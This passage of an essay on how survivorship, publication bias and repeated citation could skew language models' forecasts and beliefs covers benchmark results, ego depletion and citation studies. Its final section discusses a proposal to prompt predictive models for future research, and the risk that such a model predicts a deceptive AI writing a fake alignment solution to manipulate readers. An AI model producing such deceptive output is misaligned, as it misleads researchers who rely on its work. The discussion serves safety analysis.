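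Another problem is that the paper uses two versions of the index. The definition multiplies only the three numbers, but a second calculation also multiplies by the null result gap. For psychology, this gives 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. The gap is the difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. Even if an assistant presented every hypothesis as successful and none was true, the gap would grow from 0.56 to 1, a factor of about 1.8, so a factor of 2.18 is impossible. Chauhan notes that the index is not a probability and describes 1.22 as a "saturated regime", but doesn't explain what a difference between 1.22 and, say, 0.85 would mean in practice.

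The underlying argument doesn't depend on the index. A search tool that favours positive papers and a reviewer that favours positive proposals would both bias an assistant towards positive results, and their combined effect could be larger than either alone. To measure it, researchers would need to give an assistant a collection of papers with a known share of null results, then record the share of null results among the papers it retrieved, the findings it described and the proposals its reviewer accepted. Chauhan proposes tests of this general kind as the next step.

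## Do stories of successful projects distort estimates of success?

Companies, software projects and careers, like experiments, tend to leave more text behind when they succeed. A company that grows large attracts news stories, interviews, case studies and perhaps a biography of its founder, while one that closes after a year may leave only a dead website. Popular software has manuals, tutorials and thousands of forum questions, but software that never found users has almost none. Famous actors tell interviewers how they gave up a steady job to audition, but people who did the same and went back to office work are rarely interviewed. Public policy is a partial exception, since a failed government project can lead to an audit, an inquiry and years of angry news coverage.

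### A hundred ventures

Suppose 100 ventures start and 10 succeed. Each success yields 50 accounts, such as articles and interviews, and each failure yields one. That makes 500 accounts of success and 90 of failure, so about 85% of the accounts describe a success, although only 10% of the ventures succeeded.

A reader who knew that successes get 50 times as much coverage could divide 500 by 50 and recover the true ratio of 10 successes to 90 failures. But the answer depends heavily on that number. Someone who guessed that successes get 10 times as much coverage would get a ratio of 50 to 90 and conclude that 36% of ventures succeed.

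The reader could also count ventures instead of accounts, which gives the correct rate here because every failure left at least one account. If 60 of the 90 failures had left none, the reader would count 10 successes out of 40 ventures, or 25%. So survivorship bias can remain after a reader has allowed for uneven coverage.

### Risky practices

Missing failures can also mislead people about why some ventures succeed. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that organisations learn from a biased sample of other organisations, because many of the failures have disappeared and books and the business press concentrate on the successes. A practice that only makes results more variable can therefore look as if it improves them.

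Suppose 200 firms start with the same capital. Half follow a cautious practice and half a bold one, and any firm that loses 20% in its first year closes.

| Practice | Firms | First-year returns | Average return | Firms still open | Their average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 4% for half, 6% for half | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Bold | 100 | 30% for half, −20% for half | 5% | 50 | 30% |

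Someone who compares only the firms still open will conclude that the bold practice returns six times as much as the cautious one, although the two have the same average return. The bold practice would look just as good if its failed firms had lost 40%, even though its true average return would then be −5%. If journalists wrote only about firms that earned more than 20%, every firm in the news would be one that used the bold practice.

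Knowing the overall failure rate doesn't correct this mistake. A reader who learns that 50 of the 200 firms closed still can't tell that all 50 were bold. The mistake could be a bigger problem for a language model than getting the rate wrong. Its training text contains many statistics on how many businesses fail, but probably far fewer on how many failed after following particular advice. A model could therefore state the correct failure rate for restaurants and still recommend a strategy that ruins most restaurants that try it.

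More accounts of failure would help, but writers describe failures and successes in different terms. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell observes that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. In a biography, the word "visionary" is a good sign that the company succeeded, because the biographer knew the outcome. The same word is much weaker evidence in a pitch for a new company, where the founder chooses the adjectives and nobody knows the outcome yet. A model that applied the association from biographies to pitches would overestimate the new company's chance of success.

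### Records that include the disappointments

According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has assembled a database of more than 16,000 of them in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. Of these, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both.

Planners use such records for reference class forecasting. They pick a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), look up how far final costs exceeded forecasts, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. Dams also took 45% longer than planned. A planner whose engineers price a new railway at £1 billion might budget £1.4 billion.

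However, an average can hide very large overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that overruns on information technology projects follow a power law, a distribution in which a few extreme cases can make up much of the total. If nine projects finished on budget and a tenth went 730% over, the average overrun would be 73%. A planner who needs to be fairly sure of staying within budget therefore has to look at the whole distribution.

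Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method, and most of the comparisons they describe favour it. It made cost forecasts more accurate in a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, for instance. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, possibly because forecasts there were already good. Some critics argue that overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from optimism, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. The method can work whatever caused past errors, because it corrects for their size.

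Flyvbjerg's database may also leave out the worst failures. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, explains that it compares the cost forecast at a project's approval with the cost at completion, and forecast demand with actual demand in the first year of operation. A project abandoned halfway has no completion cost or first-year demand to compare. Välilä also shows that large forecast errors don't prove that a project was a mistake, since a railway can cost far more than planned and still be worth building. The database is not freely accessible, so a model has probably read its published averages but not the records of individual projects.

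Project plans are much easier to find, and they are optimistic for reasons unrelated to survivorship. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg blames poor forecasts on optimism bias and on strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of figures to get a project approved. Both make a plan's cost estimates too low before anyone knows how the project will end. A model trained on such plans would learn to write low budgets even if every failed project had left complete records.

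### Continuing a memoir and estimating a chance

Suppose a base model receives the first chapter of a founder's memoir, in which the founder has just quit a job and has three months' savings left. The model should predict that the company will survive, because most founders who publish a memoir about their company had one that did well. In the example of the hundred ventures, a model with perfect knowledge would give success a probability of 85% when continuing an account picked at random, but would answer 10% if asked for the chance that a new venture of the same kind will succeed.

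It is a mistake to estimate how often projects succeed from how often texts describe success. The mistake is easy to make when a request calls for both a typical document and a realistic forecast. Someone who asks an assistant for a bakery business plan wants a document that looks like a business plan, and business plans nearly always forecast a profit. But they may also rely on the plan to decide whether to open the bakery. The assistant could forecast five years of rising profits and then, if asked, correctly state how many new businesses close within five years. Its training text contains both plans and failure statistics, so a model that writes an optimistic plan may have learned the failure rate without using it in the plan.

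Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that when a scenario stated a rate, for example that 25% of applicants are accepted, all the models repeated it. The models were much easier to sway when no rate was stated. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of background to scenarios, such as whether a founder had ten years' experience in the industry or had never run a startup. GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher with a favourable sentence than with an unfavourable one, and Claude Sonnet's were 25.8 points higher. These swings are not necessarily too large, because experience may deserve some weight and invented scenarios have no true rate to check against.

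### Forecasts of new ventures

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models anonymized career histories of 9,000 startup founders and asked which founders would succeed. A founder counted as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million. The researchers included extra successful founders, so 9% of the founders in the test had succeeded, compared with about 1.9% in reality.

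The published accuracy figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about 49% of the founders, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%. The other six models picked between 0.5% (DeepSeek-V3) and 5% (GPT-4o), fewer than had actually succeeded.

A forecaster who correctly gave every founder a 9% chance would pick nobody, because each founder would be more likely to fail than succeed, so the low figures don't show that those six models were pessimistic. But if Gemini 2.5 Flash picked only founders whom it gave more than a 50% chance, its average forecast was at least 25%, far above the true rate. The nine models, all now old, had presumably been trained on many of the same success stories, so those stories alone can't explain why one model picked a hundred times as many founders as another.

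In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) instead asked models for the probability that a company would raise a Series A round (usually its first large investment from venture capital firms) within 18 months of launching on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Only 0.78% of launches led to one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat too optimistic, with an average forecast of 1.3%, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were somewhat too pessimistic, both averaging 0.5%.

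However, Ihlamur and colleagues had given the models the 0.78% figure, and a model could have matched the average by repeating it every time. The test therefore doesn't show what rate the models would have predicted without that figure. It does show that how optimistic a model's predictions are depends on the question, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked half of the founders in the other test. The true rate is also uncertain, because about 80% of launches with a working website had no match in the funding database, and Ihlamur and colleagues counted them all as unfunded.

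A model can also rank ventures well without accurately estimating how many will succeed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models compare every pair among 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the amounts the projects went on to raise, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the rankings from experienced managers and trained investors. Thirty projects is a small sample, but they launched after the models' training data ended, so the data couldn't have included the outcomes. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high overall.

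### Forecasts of how long work will take

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, an error called the planning fallacy, but AI agents mostly overestimate how long theirs will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research, and then timed them.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long |
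|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger errors in older models. Median estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-4o were four to six times the actual duration, often for tasks that took only a few seconds. OLMo3-7B, a small open model, also overestimated on easy tasks, but its estimates for the hardest tasks were only 0.39 times the actual duration.

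Models may still have learned human optimism despite these results. Suppose a programmer writes that a job will take two hours, and it takes four. A model that learned from such remarks might also estimate two hours, then finish the job in ten minutes. It would look very pessimistic even though it had copied an optimistic human estimate. Models do make some allowance for their own speed. In an earlier trial by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself. To find out whether models share the planning fallacy, researchers would have to ask them about human projects and compare the answers with a record like Flyvbjerg's.

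### Why forecasts of "yes" come out too high

Many forecasting questions ask whether some event will happen by a certain date. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 such questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. The models' average forecasts exceeded the share of questions that resolved "yes" by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 11.8 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

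Uneven coverage could produce this error, because news reports cover events that happen but usually not events that don't. But a "yes" outcome isn't always a success, since a question may ask about a war or an epidemic. Spiro suggests that the three models might have made similar errors because of overlapping training text, similar post-training or similar network designs, but does not try to separate these possible causes.

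Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models on events with no news coverage. They ran a version of the game SimCity up to a certain year, described the city to the models, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each city 1,000 times from that point to measure the true probabilities. For events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No stories about these cities exist, so they can't have caused the error, although a general habit learned from other text might have.

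Even a well-calibrated forecaster would show part of the error. Suppose the forecaster reads a report on a city that could be either of two equally common kinds. Floods have a 1% chance in one kind and a 19% chance in the other, so the right forecast is 10% for both. A test that includes only events with true probabilities below 5% will keep the first kind and drop the second, so the forecaster will seem to overestimate floods tenfold.

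The models also underestimated some probabilities. For SimCity events with middling probabilities, some models' forecasts were too high on average and others' were too low. In the strategy game FreeCiv, all 24 models' forecasts for such events were too low, even though Lee and colleagues had chosen events whose true probabilities averaged about 50%.

Cho and Koshiyama tried to measure optimism directly by asking 16 models for the probability of success in a scenario and, separately, the probability of failure. Their score is the probability of success minus (100 minus the probability of failure), which equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. By this score, they call 14 of the models optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pessimistic. But the score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism, because a model that gives success 70% and failure 50% scores +20, the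 same as a model that gives success 50% and failure 70%.

Asking about both success and failure shows whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini assigned success a probability of about 57% on average and failure about 56%. A model with this bias would also answer "yes" too often on Metaculus, and it would look optimistic if asked only about success.

Hedging can also look like optimism. If a model moves every forecast halfway towards 50%, it will seem too optimistic about a venture with a 10% chance of success, which it will put at 30%, and too pessimistic about a trial with a 75% chance of being completed, which it will put at about 63%. The models' forecasts for Fezzi's cancer trials fit this pattern, averaging somewhat below the true completion rate.

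Researchers could tell these three habits apart by testing a model on ventures that rarely succeed and on projects that usually do, and by asking it about both success and failure.

| Habit | Forecast when success is rare | Forecast when success is common | Success and failure add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting success | Too high | Too high | 100% |
| Hedging towards 50% | Too high | Too low | 100% |
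| Overrating the outcome in the question | Too high | Too high | More than 100% |

Even if a model clearly predicted success too often, success stories might not be the cause. Post-training could have made the model encouraging, or the model could have copied the optimism of people's plans. None of the tests described here separates survivorship in the training text from these other causes. As with publication bias across areas of medicine, researchers could compare industries in which ventures succeed equally often but failures get different amounts of coverage. Base models would be best for this comparison, because post-training can change forecasts a great deal. When Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their post-trained versions, the sum of the two probabilities rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs.

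## Does repetition make a weak claim look well supported?

A single scientific finding can generate a lot of text. When a team reports a striking effect, its university may issue a press release, which journalists turn into articles. Other researchers cite the paper. Reviews, textbooks and encyclopedias summarise it, and their readers repeat the claim in blog posts and forum threads. All these texts rest on the same data, so if the original result was a fluke, they are all wrong.

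### Counting texts and counting studies

Suppose 400 texts restate one positive study, while 20 texts restate two replications that found no effect. Someone who counts texts will conclude that about 95% of the evidence supports the claim, even though two of the three studies found no effect.

With the error rates from the field of 1,000 hypotheses, a positive result is 16 times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false (80% against 5%), and a null result is 4.75 times as likely when the claim is false (95% against 20%). A reader who starts at even odds and counts each study once should give this claim a 41% chance of being true. If the reader mistakes three of the 400 texts for separate positive studies, that estimate rises to 99.5%.

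A restatement can add some information. A textbook author who repeats a claim adds an informed opinion if they examined the data and would have left the claim out had the data looked weak, but adds nothing if they copied it from another textbook.

When a base model continues a new passage about this claim, the continuation should support the claim about 95% of the time, even if the model has inferred that the claim is doubtful. Hundreds of passages that mention the same 52 students and the same year probably share one source. A predictor that detected this would be better at predicting the result of the next replication but not the next restatement, and restatements make up most of the text.

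### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for one medical claim. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers believed that it also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 English-language papers on this belief from PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 675 citations between them.

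Four early papers, all from one laboratory, reported data that supported the claim. Six others reported data that contradicted or weakened it. Three of these six covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group of ten, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the others. The laboratory's reputation can't explain the difference, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory. Nobody had refuted the data in the neglected papers either.

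Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another, and found that 63% passed through a single review article and 95% through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to more than 220,000. Path counts grow very quickly in any citation network, because one new citation of a well-connected review adds thousands of paths. Still, a reader who followed the references would have kept arriving at the same few papers.

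Later papers also stated the claim more firmly than their sources did. One of the original papers suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the muscle. A later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given in support of this narrower point, nine were to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Three papers cited a study as confirmation even though three of its five patients had shown no trace of the protein.

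Greenberg then simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became as prominent as the supportive ones. This doesn't settle whether the amyloid claim is true, and the case looks extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that in research on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely as negative papers to be cited, while the ratio in the antidepressant trials was about three. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar analysis to figures on water and food, including one network of 2,926 documents. It checks how many citation chains end at a document that gives no source for the figure or doesn't contain it.

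### A model of how false claims become accepted

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which publication bias is enough for a false claim to become accepted as fact, even without selective citation. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the null ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each paper, as if journals published everything. The community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it when belief passes a threshold such as 99.9%, and drops the claim if belief falls below 0.1%.

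With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, each positive paper multiplies the odds by 16 and each null paper divides them by 4.75. Now take a false claim that researchers test 200 times, with 10 positive results and 190 null ones. If journals publish all 10 positives and 40 of the nulls, readers will reject the claim with near certainty. If journals publish only 10 of the nulls, readers who started at even odds will end up believing the false claim at odds of nearly 190,000 to 1. The balance tips at about 18 published nulls, or 9% of them. (In the full model, testing would stop as soon as belief crossed either threshold.)

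Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims became accepted even when negative results were published up to 20% or 30% as often as positive ones, depending on the thresholds, because a chance run of early positives can end the testing. In the TESS archive, null results were about 34% as likely to be published as strong ones, just above that range. For the older antidepressants, companies and journals published negative or questionable trials as such only about 9% as often as they published positive ones.

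When journals publish too few null results, the average new paper makes a false claim look better supported, so waiting for more papers only makes readers more confident in it. Flexible analysis adds to the problem by raising the false positive rate. If the actual rate is 25% but readers assume it is 5%, false claims can become accepted even when journals publish every null result.

In the model, it helps a lot if null results become easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance. This is realistic, since a result that contradicts a well-known claim is news. But the model also assumes that readers count each experiment once and can always see published null results. Readers who see the same positive study in several places and never see the null results would do worse.

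### Citations after a failed replication

People go on citing a finding after it fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap didn't close after the replication results came out. Only 12% of the roughly 2,000 later citations they examined of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

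The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the press release turned "153 more citations" into "153 times more". He and Carol Ting, who had written to him about the study, also objected to labelling a paper nonreplicable because one replication missed the significance threshold. Some of the "failed" findings may be real effects that the second study missed by chance or because it was too small.

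Other data don't support the headline result. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised*, found no link between replication and citations in about 100 papers from the psychology project, but their estimate was imprecise. Papers that replicated could have had anything from a third fewer citations to 30% more. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found that the number of citations didn't predict success in 190 replication attempts collected by other researchers, of which 80 succeeded.

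Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to each of 228 papers before and after it failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21. Other researchers' criticism of the same finding, for example, could have caused part of this fall.

It is doubtful that unreliable papers attract more citations in general. For a language model, which learns from whatever text people go on producing, it matters more that a failed replication barely slows the production of new text about the original finding. If a paper gained 21 citations a year after a failed replication, as in Clark and colleagues, and 12% of them acknowledged the failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, it would gain about 208 citations in ten years, only 25 of which would mention the failure.

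### Ego depletion

Ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, went through this process in public. In the standard experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control and another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on it because they have used up some of their willpower.

An early meta-analysis covered 198 such tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), who worked on that analysis, say in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that it found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. They add that another team later corrected for bias in the small studies and got an estimate close to zero.

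Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. The resulting paper, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), reported an average effect of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. A second project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), found an effect of 0.06 with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. Its data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of roughly 0.3.

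In this case, counting studies would not have kept readers from overrating the claim. The supporting studies were real, and a simple count after 2021 would still have given 83 against 2. If the bias correction was right, publication had already filtered the studies before anyone began to repeat their conclusions. A reader would have to correct for both the filtering and the repetition, and even a model that could trace every text back to its study would have corrected only for the repetition.

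The theory may still be partly right. Dang (2016) objected that the first task in the 23-laboratory replication, which involved crossing out certain letters, left out most of what made the original version tiring. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a much harder task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes and found effects of 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples with 2,078 participants. Defenders of the theory had already written, in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), that its replicability "has now been well established". That is too strong given the 2021 project, whose organisers had designed it to test the theory fairly with two different tasks. A short task probably does little, while a long and exhausting one may have a modest effect. Even the favourable new estimates are about half of the 0.62 that the early literature suggested.

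### What training does with repeated claims

Language models recall facts better if the facts appear often in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that this pattern forms early in pretraining. Such tests use true facts, so they measure how repetition affects memory. A model might remember a common claim well and also remember that it is false.

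Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems are more informative about conflicting statements, since a model there came to prefer a consistent false rule once that rule had a modest majority. Krestnikov also varied how consistent the errors were, while keeping correct and false solutions equally common. The smallest model preferred the correct solution to a false one in 47% of comparisons when all the errors followed one rule, and in 79% when the errors were split between two rules.

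Despite this apparent large gain in accuracy, the total probability on the correct solutions stayed at 48%. The two kinds of false answer split the remaining 52%, so each looked weak beside the correct answer. An answer can therefore rank first because the alternatives are inconsistent with each other, whether or not it is true.

Criticism of a famous finding may be underrepresented in a model's answers because critics object in different ways. People who repeat the finding write much the same thing, whereas one critic writes that the effect is zero, another that it is small, and a third that nobody has measured it properly. If half of the texts repeat the claim and the other half divide equally among five objections, the claim is five times as common as any one objection. A model that always gives the most likely answer will repeat the claim, even though half of what it read was critical.

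Consistency seems to matter more than the source of a claim, as it did when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a similar result for text in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. An assistant that searches the web faces a similar conflict when it retrieves eight pages based on one study and one page reporting a failed replication.

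These experiments vary the number of statements, but they don't separate the number of texts from the number of independent studies. Researchers could do this by adapting the setup in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which continues a model's pretraining on pairs of biographies that differ in one detail, such as where a person studied, and traces how the network recalls both versions. A test of repetition could instead use invented scientific findings, some with one study and 400 restatements and others with 20 studies and 20 restatements of each. Researchers would then ask the model how likely each finding was to hold up in a new experiment. If it gave both kinds of finding the same chance, its estimates would depend on the number of texts rather than the number of studies.

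### Why removing duplicates leaves the paraphrases

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, partly because models tend to memorise passages they see many times. The standard methods look for identical text, or for documents that share a large proportion of their short word sequences. They work well on a press release 200 websites reprinted word for word.

Deduplication methods are much less effective against a claim that many people have put in their own words. The sentences "Students who resisted biscuits gave up sooner on a puzzle" and "Turning down a snack left volunteers with less persistence" make the same point but share no two-word sequence. If 200 of the 400 supportive texts in the earlier example were copies of one press release, removing the duplicates would leave 201 supportive texts and 20 critical ones, so support would fall only from 95% to 91%.

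A filter that compared meanings could catch these paraphrases, but it would also remove real replications, because two laboratories that independently confirm an effect will describe it in similar terms. To tell repetition from confirmation, the filter would have to work out which study each text relies on. People who conduct meta-analyses do this by hand for a few dozen papers at a time.

### The papers that models recommend

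Repetition also affects which papers a model suggests as evidence. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers with the references hidden. They asked it to suggest a reference for each gap, without access to the web. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. The median real suggestion had 1,326 more citations than the median reference the papers actually cited.

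The preference remained when Algaba and colleagues compared papers of similar age, title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 behaved similarly. All three models are now old. One possible explanation is that a model without a search tool can name only the papers it remembers, which are mostly the famous ones. If so, the result doesn't show that the models judged those papers to be better.

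Either way, when someone asks a model for the evidence behind a claim, it will tend to name the famous original and leave out the little-known replication. Dougherty and Horne's results suggest that a famous paper is no more likely to hold up than an obscure one. If researchers then cite the papers the model names, the original will become even more famous.

### Retracted papers and famous failures

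A journal that retracts a paper withdraws it from the record, usually because of errors or misconduct. Chauhan notes that the Retraction Watch database lists well over 50,000 retractions, and that retracted papers often keep attracting favourable citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that a retraction reduces citations considerably. But it doesn't change the news stories, reviews and forum posts that have already restated the result. A developer may also have collected the paper before it was retracted, in a copy with no retraction notice.

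Marking a paper as retracted might not be enough, since Penman's models mostly failed to treat documents as fiction even when the text included a statement that its contents were untrue. Retractions are easier to handle in an assistant that searches for papers, because software can check each paper against a list of retractions before the model reads it. Chauhan points out that the model can't discount a retracted paper if nothing in its input mentions the retraction.

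It is hard to test whether models endorse retracted findings. Journals sometimes retract a paper for plagiarism or a breach of ethics, and its conclusion may still be true. A model may also reject a retracted claim only because it sounds implausible, without having learned of the retraction. A fair test would compare retracted papers with similar ones that still stand, using separate questions about the claim and the paper's status. It should also include requests for practical advice, because a model might correctly identify a paper as retracted and still rely on its result when planning an experiment.

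However, people also write a lot about famous failures. Journals wanted to publish large tests of ego depletion because the theory was so well known, much as in Nissen and colleagues' model, and the disappointing results became a standard example in discussions of unreliable research. Models recall facts better when those facts appear often, so they are probably more likely to recall this failure than a failed replication of some minor finding. Chauhan's worry that an assistant might recommend ego depletion without having learned its history therefore seems more serious for obscure findings, where the original has a few dozen citations and the replication has none.

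A failed replication can also get too much attention. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defender of the theory complains that the press eagerly covered the failed replication but hardly reported later evidence for the theory. The account is partisan, but the imbalance is plausible. A model that learned from such coverage might call the theory debunked more confidently than the 2025 results justify. Because celebrated failures get so much coverage, researchers who test models only on them will also overestimate how well models keep track of failed replications in general.

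## What does a prompt for a top journal or a future breakthrough select?

Someone who wants to know whether a drug works could prompt a model with the name of a leading medical journal, or with the date 2040, when scientists will presumably know more. Hubinger and colleagues argue in detail for this kind of prompting because they wanted a safe way to get useful work out of very capable models.

### Predicting the research that people would write

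Hubinger and colleagues start from a model that only predicts what its training "camera" would show. The user gives it observations that make a useful human-written document likely, then reads the document it predicts. For example, the user might supply an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. Predicting the outcome requires predicting what the researcher would do in the meantime. The paper's main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, but Hubinger and colleagues expect the approach to work for other hard tasks too.

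This approach is appealing partly because it gives the user the kind of work a human would produce. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to have a model predict what another AI system would write, because that system might be dangerous. They also argue that prediction is a simpler goal than, say, satisfying human preferences, so training is less likely to produce a model that only pretends to pursue it. In 2023 they thought this approach was the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a model.

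Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version of such a prompt on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. They point out that the model is only predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be its best attempt at solving it. The added words led the model to write a more ambitious document, but nothing in the output shows that it was more accurate.

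Some of the risks they discuss are fairly mild. A title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could belong to a serious book or to an April Fools' joke. Users can make the joke less likely by adding observations to the prompt, such as news coverage or signed endorsements from researchers.

A more serious risk arises when the requested document is better than people could plausibly have written. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by two great human players in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, a model might predict that a full solution to alignment appearing next year would most likely come from a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. Suppose the model gives human researchers a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a real solution next year, and a deceptive AI a 1 in 2,000 chance of publishing a convincing fake. If a convincing solution does appear,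 it has a one in three chance of being fake. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without some remedy, the method is safe only if the future was already going to be safe.

A prompt for an ordinary scientific paper also selects every process that could have produced the paper, in proportion to how often each one does. A striking result can come from a large effect or a lucky error.

### Striking results and lucky errors

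Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.20 standard deviations and many teams test it, each with about 89 people in the treatment group and 89 in the control group. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors in the estimate, is then 0.15. An estimate has to exceed about 0.29 to be significant.

| Estimates included | Share of studies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.20 |
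| Above 0.29 (significant) | 27% | 0.39 |
| Above 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.56 |

The averages in the last two rows come from a standard formula for the part of a bell curve above a cutoff:

average = true effect + standard error × (height of the curve at the cutoff ÷ area above the cutoff).

The height and area come from the standard bell curve, with the cutoff measured in standard errors from the true effect. A cutoff of 0.50 is two standard errors above 0.20, where the curve's height is 0.0540 and the area beyond it is 0.0228. The average is therefore 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.0540 / 0.0228, or about 0.56.

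This is the winner's curse again. The true effect is the same in every study, so the estimates above 0.50 differ from the others only by chance. Even a model that had learned that the true effect was exactly 0.20 would write about 0.56 if the prompt made clear that the paper reported an effect above 0.50.

Low power makes the exaggeration worse. These studies have a power of 27%, and their significant estimates are nearly twice the true effect. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* puts the median power of clinical trials at 13%. At that power, significant estimates would average about three times the true effect.

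In real fields, some effects are larger than others, so a striking result is also evidence of a large true effect. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 treatments have a true effect of 0.20 and the other ten have one of 0.60. With one study of each, about 22 or 23 of the small effects and seven or eight of the large ones will give estimates above 0.50. A striking result therefore raises the chance that a treatment has a large effect from 1% to 25%. But these striking estimates average 0.58, while the true effects behind them average only 0.30. A prompt for such a result might help someone find promising treatments, but it would badly mislead them about how well the treatments work.

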